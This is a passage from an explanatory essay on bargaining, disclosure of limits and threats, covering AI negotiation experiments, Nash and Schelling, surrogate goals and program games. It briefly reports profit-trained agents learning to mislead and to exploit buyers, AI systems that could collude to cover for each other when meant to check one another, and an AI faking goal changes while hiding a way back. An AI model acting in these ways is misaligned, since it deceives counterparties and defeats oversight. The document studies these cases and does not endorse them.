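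The rules of the game explain part of the conflict with theory. Neither side could make a final offer, because both named a price at once in the last round. Suppose the seller would accept $1.80, the buyer would pay $2.50, and each expects the other to name $2.00. The seller has no reason to name another price, since a higher one would end the talks and a lower one would reduce what it receives. The buyer is in the same position. The same reasoning applies to any price between the two limits, so an agent that knows both limits still doesn't know which price to insist on, and a stubborn opening can determine the price. However, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found qualitatively similar results in some preliminary trials where agents took turns making offers, so the rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

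Agents can also fail to use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side privately cared about some more than others. An informed agent received a ranked list of what the other side cared about most. The list covered preferences rather than limits, but a skilled negotiator could use it to trade terms it hardly values for terms it wants.

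The informed agents understood the information, and by the middle of the talks their stated beliefs about their opponents' priorities were more than 70% accurate. But when only the seller had the list, buyers did better by an average of 0.069 and sellers did worse by an average of 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. With 100 trials in each condition, the sellers' loss could be due to chance, but the result is still strong evidence against a large gain for the informed side.

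Sellers tended to use what they knew to accommodate the buyer, conceding the car model or interior the buyer preferred without getting a higher price in return. The final price depended strongly on the first price mentioned and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in exchange. This did not make deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

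### Training for profit

Such softness may not last if developers train their negotiators to make money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's own share of the gain. They trained buyers and sellers separately, using two algorithms for each role, and had them bargain against the untrained model.

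Training made the buyers better at using a known limit. When they knew the seller's limit and the seller did not know theirs, training lowered the price by about 45% of the gain. The drop was about 30% when both sides knew the limits and 12–21% when the buyer did not know the seller's. Because the researchers had trained the buyers in the first condition, some of the difference may reflect practice rather than the value of the information.

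The trained sellers, by contrast, raised the price by 33% to 49% of the gain in every condition, whether or not they knew the buyer's limit, so they mostly learned to demand more. One version pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers who traded lost money on average. A rational buyer would have refused those terms, so exploitation on that scale depended on buyers making mistakes. The seller's demands also reduced the share of talks that ended in agreement by 28 percentage points.

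Training also made the agents less honest, although nothing in the reward encouraged lying. Trained buyers relied heavily on their messages. One version paid below the midpoint price by 22% of the gain when it could write to the seller, but by only 1% when it could not. Without messages, trained sellers still got high prices but closed far fewer deals. A model trained in both roles against itself did not learn to split the gain evenly. Prices favoured the seller, and more negotiations failed.

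Not all training makes a model a harder bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in a setting where neither side knew the other's limit. Training the models first to imitate example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra profit. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from foolishly accepting.

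### More goods and more traders

A known limit affects who gets the gain and whether the two sides agree, and when they bargain over several goods, it can also affect the size of the total gain. Erdogan and colleagues had agents swap two kinds of resource, each holding plenty of what the other preferred. GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the largest possible total gain when they knew only how the other side ranked the resources, but 90.8% when they knew the exact values.

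From the exact values, the agents had learned how to take more at each other's expense. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity for this, it gained 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total while the first agent lost 22.5. Exact values were more useful when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, they increased the total gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged.

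Full information did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Nine of the ten models did worse when they knew one another's exact values and costs than when they knew only how these ranked. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the possible gain to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

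The rules still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. But sellers asked for more above their costs, and most buyers bid further below their values, so pairs that should have traded did not. In the running example, disclosure always prevents war because only one side makes an offer. If both sides know the limits and try to claim most of the gain at the same time, disclosure can instead cause bargaining to break down.

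In a smaller auction experiment with 15 markets and four models, only one side received the exact figures. The sellers' share of the gain fell when only the buyers were informed and rose when only the sellers were. The informed side did benefit here, even though nobody could make a final offer in the usual sense. One likely reason is that every price was final once submitted, so an informed trader could aim at the other side's limit without facing counteroffers from a stubborn opponent.

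Who receives the information also matters. In two-resource markets, Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model mediate, with instructions to maximise the total gain. All four models tested as mediators came close to the maximum when given the exact values. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with less detail.

### Limits that leak during bargaining

Real negotiators are seldom told the other side's limit, but they may discover it anyway. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five older models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with both limits private. The most successful seller opened far above its cost and came down gradually over several rounds, so that each buyer's resistance revealed how much it would pay. This seller earned the largest share of the gain and had the highest rate of agreement. Buyers that conceded quickly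 revealed their limits and got the smallest share.

An agent can reveal a limit without making any concession. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers. Some versions of the agent received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies often and wants a reliable premium product. They wrote each description to suggest a particular willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, without naming a sum. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay.

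On average, each additional dollar of intended willingness to pay raised the estimate by a dollar. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts made little difference, because the agent's questions and the trade-offs it considered still revealed how much the customer would pay. For agents that instead received an exact budget and an order to keep it secret, each extra dollar raised the estimate by only 21 cents.

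Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could infer about a buyer's limit, but not what the seller could charge. The other experiments suggest that the two can be very different. A seller that posts a take-it-or-leave-it price could profit almost directly from such an estimate, but one that has to haggle might gain nothing from it.

### How far the results carry

In these experiments, agents that knew the other side's limit usually exploited it if they could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or had trained for profit. But neither condition guaranteed exploitation. Most models in the six-message games knew the limit and had the final offer, yet still shared the gain. Trained sellers demanded more even when they did not know the limit. A responder that discloses its limit is therefore relying partly on how its opponent tends to behave, which can differ between models, as it did between the two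 versions of Grok.

Most of the AI experiments also used self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself, so their results may reflect the quirks of one model rather than a general rule. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer had private information about demand. Buyers in self-play took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the best models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping their roles as buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

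AI agents may also look milder than they are when tested without the people they represent. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user during the talks. Across seven games and eight models, agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, bargained more aggressively and misled their opponents more often. The extra earnings disappeared when the user replied only with neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

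These experiments differ from a war most in their stakes. The models in *Used Car Salesbots?* haggled over groceries worth a few dollars, and they were told that a profitable deal always existed. An uninformed buyer could open with a price the seller could not accept, lose only one round and try again. At least 97.5% of talks ended in a deal. In the running example, a proposer that makes the same mistake in a final offer to a strong responder starts a war.

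## Threats tailored to what an agent is known to value

A low offer doesn't change the disagreement point. A strong responder with a known limit of 50 still gets 50 because it can always fight instead. A threat makes fighting worse for the responder. If the proposer can make the responder lose something else whenever talks fail, the responder will accept less than 50. How much less depends on how badly it wants to avoid that loss, so the proposer gains from knowing what the responder values as well as what it would settle for.

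In *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling takes an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, governing in the Duke's place, holds a prisoner he plans to execute. He has no reason to torture the man until the man's sister arrives to plead for his life. Angelo is attracted to her and proposes a dishonourable bargain. When she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in. She is worse off for having come, because she has shown Angelo what she cares about and given him the chance to threaten her.

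### Threats, warnings and hard offers

Schelling defines a threat as a party's statement that it will respond to something by doing what it would, at that point, rather not do. If it would want to act that way regardless, he calls the statement a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. A strong responder that says it will fight if offered less than 50 is giving a warning, since war is worth 50 to it. A proposer that offers 50 and no more is making a hard offer, which does not change the consequences of refusal. A tailored threat is one the threatener chooses because it knows what the target most wants to avoid.

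A threat can be difficult to distinguish from a hard offer. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss an AI that wants to rewrite its goals so that it never gives in to blackmail. They point out that it would first need to know what blackmail is. Someone who refuses to accept less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also refusing to deal except on her own terms.

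### Nash's model of chosen threats

Nash's 1950 bargaining solution took the outcome without a deal as fixed, but his 1953 model, restated in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), lets the two sides choose it. Each side first picks a threat, which is the action it will take if there is no agreement. The two threats set the disagreement point, and the sides then reach the deal that the 1950 solution prescribes for that point. In equilibrium, neither side can get a better deal by switching to another threat.

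The effect of a threat is easy to calculate when the sides can pay each other in something they value equally. Let S be the total they can share if they agree, d1 what the threatener gets if they don't, and d2 what the target gets. An even split of the gain leaves the threatener with

d1 + (S − d1 − d2) / 2 = (S + d1 − d2) / 2.

A threat that would harm the target by h and the threatener by k lowers d2 by h and d1 by k. It therefore improves the threatener's settlement by (h − k) / 2 and worsens the target's by the same amount. Neither side suffers the threatened harm if they settle.

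Because S doesn't change, the threatener wants to make d1 − d2 as large as possible when choosing threats, and the target wants to make it as small as possible. Harsanyi noted in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that the best threats in Nash's model have the same properties as good play in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the target owns a warehouse, a bridge and a cathedral, and the threatener has the means to destroy one of them.

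| Asset | Target's loss | Threatener's cost | Improvement in the threatener's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bridge | 30 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Cathedral | 60 | 5 | 27.5 |

A threatener that doesn't know how much the target values each asset can only pick one at random, and gains 14.2 on average. One that knows the target's values threatens the cathedral and gains 27.5. The target therefore loses 13.3 more on average by disclosing its preferences.

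Such a threat can do much more damage than a low offer. A strong responder that splits the gain from avoiding war evenly gets 60. If the proposer can also threaten the responder's cathedral, failed talks would leave the responder with 50 − 60 = −10 and the proposer with 30 − 5 = 25. Splitting the gain from agreement evenly would then give the responder 32.5, less than the 50 it could have secured by fighting before the threat.

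Disclosure matters so much in this example because the threatener can threaten only one asset. If it could destroy all three at a cost of 5 each, it would threaten them all and gain 42.5 whether or not it knew their values. If each cost 15 to destroy, a threatener that didn't know the values would still threaten all three and gain 27.5, while an informed one would leave out the warehouse, which costs more to destroy than it is worth to the target, and gain 30. A list of what a party values is therefore most useful to an opponent with limited means.

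Nash's even split also assumes that both sides know how much the threat would hurt, so it doesn't apply when the threatener doesn't know the target's values. Suppose instead that the threatener names a sum and binds itself to destroy one asset unless the target pays. If it knows the target's values, it threatens the cathedral and demands 60. If it doesn't, its best plan is to pick an asset at random and demand 30. The target pays two times in three. Otherwise the asset is the warehouse, and the target refuses, so the threatener spends 5 destroying it. The threatener gains 18.3 on average. Disclosure raises the target's average loss from 23.3 to 60, but the threatener no longer destroys anything. Revealing a limit has the same mixed effect when it ends a war but deprives the responder of its information rent.

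The two versions also differ on which threats are worth making. In Nash's model, a threat that would hurt the threatener more than the target is useless, because h − k is negative. Schelling denies that threats in general have to hurt the target more. A driver in a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. Schelling explains that Nash's threatener commits only to what happens without a deal and leaves the terms open, whereas his own threatener insists on a particular outcome. For that threatener, the harm it would suffer by carrying out the threat matters only if the threat fails.

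### Three ways a threat can fail

A threat has to be credible. Once the target has refused, destroying the cathedral would leave the threatener 5 worse off and gain it nothing, so a target that expects the threatener to act sensibly can ignore the threat. Nash's model avoids this problem by assuming that threats are irrevocable. In practice, Schelling writes, people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. They can stake their reputation, define the offence so precisely that they have no room to back down, or hand the decision to an agent known to be ruthless. The target also has no reason to give in if the threatener seems likely to destroy the cathedral anyway.

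The threat also has to reach someone who can understand it and comply. Schelling's examples suggest that taking options away from a player can help that player, contrary to one of the axioms behind Nash's model. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Soldiers who do not speak the local language may be better at putting down an uprising because the rebels cannot easily intimidate them. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often cultivate values that make them harder to discipline, such as indifference to their own injury.

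The secret ballot protects voters in a related way. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot show that he obeyed a threat, so anyone considering a threat knows that the punishment could not depend on his vote. Verifiable disclosure would remove this protection. A party that opens itself to complete inspection also shows that it can hear and understand a threat.

These defences work only if the threatener knows about them in time. If it wrongly believes its message got through, it may carry out the threat, and both sides lose. Schelling therefore advises a target to show disbelief or obstinacy before the threatener commits itself, because being out of town when the threat arrives doesn't help once the threatener is bound to act.

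Finally, the threatener has to expect the target to give in. If a target reliably refuses threats and others know this, they have no reason to threaten it.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to aim at

Another defence is to make threats harmless instead of preventing them. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes an agent, Alice, who cares most about staying alive. She also gives herself the goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Baumann calls the added aversion a surrogate goal and credits Caspar Oesterheld with the original idea.

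The people who deploy an AI agent could build in such a goal from the start. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner has told his AI agent to treat the rival burning $100 as being as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and puts the same pressure on the agent. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the business is unharmed.

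In the cathedral example, the target could make its agent treat the threatener burning 5 of its own money as a loss of 60. This surrogate goal would spare the target the actual loss of 60 when talks fail. If one threat in ten ended in refusal, the target would save an average of 6 per threat. The target would concede just as much in a settlement, however, and the threatener would still gain 27.5. Baumann states that surrogate goals do not stop extortionists from gaining resources, and suggests combining them with other defences.

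A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) define a safe Pareto improvement as a commitment that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played without it. Their example is based on Chicken, a game in which each player dares or swerves. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

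| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves each player with the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, so each should make the same choice. Both can therefore sign even if each expects the other to swerve. An agreement to take turns winning would fail in that case, because each player would think it was giving something up.

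To put this into practice, the players first commit to real actions that depend on which word each of them then writes down, "dare" or "swerve". The words have no other effect. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second makes a concession it would never choose alone, worth 8 to the first player and 0 to the second, and the first pays the second 3. The guarantee assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way.

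Surrogate goals rest on a similar assumption. The target only has to ensure that the same bargaining takes place over something harmless. It doesn't have to work out whether the threatener would have made a threat, or whether its own agent would have given in. If it wanted to pay the threatener to go away, it would have to estimate how strong the threatener's position was.

### Why the surrogate has to be visible

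A surrogate goal protects the target only if the threatener knows about it and believes in it. Baumann points out that the threatener acts on its beliefs about Alice's goals, so if it thinks the platinum sphere is a trick, it will threaten her life as before. The surrogate goal then neither helps nor hurts her. Pretending to have the goal might work even better than having it, since Alice could then refuse the threat without distress, but threateners know this and have reason to doubt her. Alice therefore benefits from being able to prove her preferences. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems might prove theirs by letting others run faithful simulations of them.

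Once Alice really hates platinum spheres, she would rather nobody knew, because telling people invites threats to make the spheres. She would find it easier to announce the change in her values before making it.

The target can prove its surrogate goal without revealing what else it values. A threatener that cannot tell the cathedral from the warehouse expects a randomly chosen asset to be worth about 33 to the target. If the target's agent demonstrably treats burning 5 in money as a loss of 34, threatening to burn money gains the threatener 14.5, slightly more than the 14.2 it would expect from threatening an asset. The target then concedes about half as much as it would to a threatener that knew about the cathedral, and all three assets are safe. At least in this example, the target does best by disclosing only its surrogate goal.

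Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, but they tried it only on GPT-3.5.

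A three-step method came a close second. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat against the surrogate goal. If so, it rewrote the threat as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responded in a fresh copy of the conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. The researchers separated the steps because the model might be less likely to give in if the context included the fact that no real harm would follow.

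The three-step method also had the smallest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. These experiments tested only the target's behavior, since the threats were written into the scenarios and no threatener had to decide whether to believe the surrogate was real.

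### Threateners that ignore the surrogate

Even a threatener that believes the agent cares about the surrogate may not target it, because if the agent cares equally about the surrogate and the real goal, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the real goal. But if a threatener overlooks the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, the agent is then more likely to refuse a threat that would do real harm if carried out.

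A threatener may also combine the two threats to increase the pressure. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that Alice hates more the larger it is. A threatener who wants more pressure can then threaten to make a bigger sphere. A further complication is that Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere may trouble only Alice.

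Hidden costs are harder to deal with. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers threateners that privately know how costly each threat would be to carry out, for instance because it would damage their reputation. Suppose that destroying the cathedral costs most threateners 5 but some only 2, and the target can't tell them apart. A threatener with the lower cost gains 29 by threatening the cathedral and 27.5 by threatening to burn 5, so it chooses the cathedral. The target could get it to switch by raising its agent's aversion to burning money from 60 to 64, which makes that threat worth 29.5. But then every threatener gains 29.5, up from 27.5 for most and 29 for the rest, so extortion becomes more profitable.

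Baumann argues that if a surrogate makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish the target for adopting it, to discourage others from doing the same, and they would aim that punishment at what the target originally cared about. He therefore wants a surrogate that makes threats neither more nor less profitable. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) finds that when each side is unsure about the other, it is hard for a surrogate to do this and also reliably deflect threats.

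### The cost of changing one's own preferences

An agent that acquires a new goal will sometimes act on it when it should be doing something else. Baumann tries to limit this by choosing an object that almost never occurs naturally, or by having the goal take effect only when someone makes a threat. The second approach requires the agent to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which brings back the barista problem.

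Miller and colleagues see both an opportunity and a danger in such changes. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could make itself hate green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal. But other agents know that it would rather fake a change of goals than undergo one, so they will look for a hidden mechanism for restoring the old goals later. The AI has to look for one too, in case an earlier version of itself planted it. An agent that can rewrite its goals to win back trust also has less to lose by breaking its word, so others have less reason to rely on its reputation.

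A series of changes can also leave an agent with goals it would never have agreed to at the start. In another of their examples, the paperclip maker allies itself with an AI that wants thumbtacks, and both change their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because under their new goals the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change looked like an improvement when it accepted it. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made the first change only on the condition that it never accept a later one that would be a loss by its original goal.

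These drawbacks matter less for a method that changes only how an agent responds to certain threats, as the three-step procedure does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes an approach that needs no new aversion. Each side acts through a computer program that includes a provision for renegotiation. If the programs would otherwise end in a wasteful clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. However, both sides have to include the provision, whereas a target can adopt a surrogate goal without the threatener's agreement.

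## When the decision procedure itself is known

A party's preferences don't determine how it will answer an offer. Suppose two strong responders both value war at 50, so either would do better to accept 55 than to fight. One accepts, but the other has bound itself to refuse anything below 60 and goes to war. They have the same preferences but different decision procedures, the rules or programs that turn offers and threats into replies. An opponent that knows a responder's preferences may still have to guess how it will behave. If the opponent also knows the procedure, the responder may do much worse or much better.

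The first responder accepts anything better than war, so a proposer with a final offer gives it 50. A proposer that can predict this responder can gain an advantage even when the responder makes the final offer, which would normally let it demand 70. Before the talks, the proposer binds itself to refuse any deal that gives the responder more than 51. The responder can then have either 51 or a war worth 50, so it asks for 51. The commitment cuts the responder's share by 19 without changing either side's preferences.

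The second responder gets 60, even when the proposer's offer is final. Offering 60 leaves the proposer with 40, while anything lower starts a war that leaves it with 30. Even if everyone knows that war is worth only 50 to this responder, the proposer can't exploit that if it learns of the refusal rule before making its offer and believes the responder will keep to it. Keeping to the rule is hard because, once the proposer has offered 55, refusing leaves the responder 5 worse off. A person might then give way, but a computer program that nobody can alter would still refuse.

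### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program to act for it and each program can read the others' text before choosing a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls these program games or open-source games. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own program.

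Tennenholtz's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 each. Suppose instead that each player submits a program to choose their move, and both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch.

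The same trick works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the running example with a strong responder, this covers every division that gives the responder between 50 and 70. Programs that can read each other can therefore always avoid the war, but the theorem gives no reason to expect 60 rather than 51 or 69.

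Comparing texts is also a fragile way to cooperate, since one stray space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that run each other, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. Other programs look for proofs, such as DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation depends on proving the other's.

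Programs may not need complete information about each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this dangerous when AI systems are meant to check one another, because the systems could cooperate by covering up for each other. Bargainers face the difficulty of having many ways to cooperate in a dispute over shares, rather than the one obvious way in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

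### Three programs in an ultimatum game

Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 thinks an even split is fair. It could submit any of three programs:

- Accept any positive amount.
- Accept 50 or more, and refuse everything else.
- Accept 50 or more. If the proposer tries to keep a larger amount k, accept with a probability slightly below 50/k.

If the proposer tries to keep 60, the third program accepts with a chance just under 50/60, or about 83%. The proposer then averages just under 60 × 50/60 = 50, so it gains nothing by being greedy. If the program sets its chance of accepting one percentage point below 50/k, where k is the amount the proposer tries to keep, the proposer's average falls slightly as k grows, from 49.4 when it tries to keep 60 to 49.1 when it tries to keep 90.

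The table shows how each program does against two proposers. One reads the responder's program and makes the most profitable offer. The other always offers 40, perhaps because it did more of the work and believes it deserves 60. Each cell gives the proposer's average payoff, then the responder's.

| Responder's program | Proposer that reads it | Proposer that always offers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive amount | 99, 1 | 60, 40 |
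| Accept only 50 or more | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Accept unfair offers with a set probability | 50, 50 | 49.4, 32.9 |

The second and third programs do equally well against a proposer that adapts to them, but the third does much better when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, because it gives up only part of the gain. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which restates the rule for a sum of 10, notes that a low offer "could be an honest mistake".

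The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the principle behind this rule in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He advised accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have got from a fair one. In his example, two agents would get 12 each from a fair deal and 8 each without a deal. An agent that accepts 9 while the other takes 14 invites everyone who can read its code to offer the same. It can safely accept 10 while the other takes 11, because the other would have got 12 from a fair deal.

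Yudkowsky's post did not mention probabilities, but a commenter suggested accepting an unfair split of 11 and 13 with 80% probability, which gives the other side an average of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the fair amount. *Ultimatum Game*, an online article on decision theory, credits Yudkowsky with a version in which the other side averages slightly less than the fair amount. A responder offered $4 out of $10 accepts with 83% probability, so the proposer averages $4.98.

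When refusal means war, the responder has to compare the proposer's gains over war instead of whole shares. If the responder thinks 60 is fair, a fair offer gains the proposer 10 compared with fighting. An offer of 55 would gain the proposer 15, so the responder should accept it with a probability just under 10/15, or two thirds. A proposer that insists on 55 then ends up at war about one time in three. The responder also has to know what the proposer would get elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer accepts half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price, then makes the same deal next door. The buyer gets the full quantity at the low price, so the rule hasn't deterred it.

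Human responders reject low offers more often than the rule prescribes. In results quoted in *Ultimatum Game* for splitting $10, they accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and only 45% of $3 offers, so a proposer that offered $3 averaged $3.15. The article suggests that rejecting so often could make sense when some people are more lenient. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a 70% chance, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few accept it with a 90% chance, which gives $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart, offering $3 beats an even split once more than one responder in 14 is lenient. The firmer responders would gain by letting the proposer read their programs.

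But the proposer must not be able to predict the random draw. If it could tell in advance whether the program in the table would accept a given offer, it would keep 99 about half the time and otherwise demand the most the program would accept. It would average more than 80 and never be refused.

### When one side can simulate the other

In a program game, both players can read each other's programs without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can inspect the other, and must give up some payoff to do so. That player runs a copy of the other to learn its move, then makes the best reply.

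In the paper's main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each make $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she refuses to hire it, and nobody gains. If the company shares some of the AI's code, she can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do.

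The company can't promise to cooperate every time, because Alice would then skip the $7,000 simulation and trust the AI, which would tempt the company to cheat. In the equilibrium where she deals with the company, the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice pays for the simulation five times in six. She averages $16,250 and the company $25,000, so both gain from the company's openness. Kovařík and colleagues proved that sufficiently cheap simulation makes such an improvement possible whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. There can still be another equilibrium in which Alice refuses to deal.

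In another of their examples, simulation harms both players. Two partners could start a business and make 100 each. One would protect the money with a password. The other would never risk prison by guessing it, but could steal everything by simulating the first partner's choice of password, if it could do so cheaply. The first partner foresees this and declines to start the business. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator.

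The simulator can also be the one that loses. The table shows a game in which Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with left whatever Row does, so Row plays down and gets 2, while Column gets 1. But if Row is going to simulate Column and make the best reply, Column can commit to right, knowing that Row will answer with up. Row then gets only 1 and Column gets 2. Kovařík and colleagues show that free simulation adds this worse equilibrium for Row, and that paying Row to simulate removes the better one. They note the same effect in Chicken and in games about threats, where subsidised simulation eliminates the simulator's favourite outcome. A proposer that reads a responder's vow to refuse anything below 60 is in Row's position.

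These results assume that the simulator can predict the other player's exact move, even if that player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probability of each move. Alice now stands to gain $20,000 from a cooperative robot and lose $100,000 to a dishonest one, and simulating the robot costs $2,000. A robot that cooperates slightly more than 83.3% of the time is just worth trusting, so its owner has no reason to make it more honest. Alice's expected profit is then too small to cover the cost of simulating, so she walks away, as she would if she couldn't simulate the robot at all.

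She can do better if she can also trust the robot partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it doesn't. She then trusts it fully only if it cooperates at least 88% of the time. The owner prefers full trust and usually supplies a robot that meets this standard, so both can profit if simulation is cheap. Hiding the draw can also be useful in itself. In the password example, the money is safe if the partner picks a password at random and the other side learns only the probabilities. The 2024 paper proves that revealing probabilities produces a better result than revealing moves in some games where the simulated player needs privacy.

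### True announcements that steer a cautious opponent

Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, show that an opponent who knows an agent always prepares for the worst can steer that agent by telling it the truth, even though such an agent looks hard to exploit.

In their smallest example, A moves left or right, and B then picks one of two outcomes. Going left gives A either 0 or 2, and going right gives A either 1 or 3. A compares the worst cases and goes right, because 1 is more than 0. B then picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2, because B prefers it too. But suppose B first announces, truthfully, that if A goes left, B will pick the outcome worth 2 to A. The worst case on the left is now 2, so A goes left, and B gets 3 instead of 2. The announcement raises the payoff A can be sure of from 1 to 2, but lowers the payoff A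 receives from 3 to 2.

In a longer game where each side makes n choices between two options, B needs at most n such announcements to bring about any ending this method can reach. With ten choices each, the game has more than a million possible endings, and B needs at most ten announcements. The method cannot reach every ending, and in one example B can bring about only four of 16.

A could have protected itself by considering what B wanted. B's announcement in the small example only stated what B would have done anyway, and A could have worked out that going right would lead to 3. A was vulnerable because its procedure ignored B's incentives and B knew it.

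### Commitments that do not fit together

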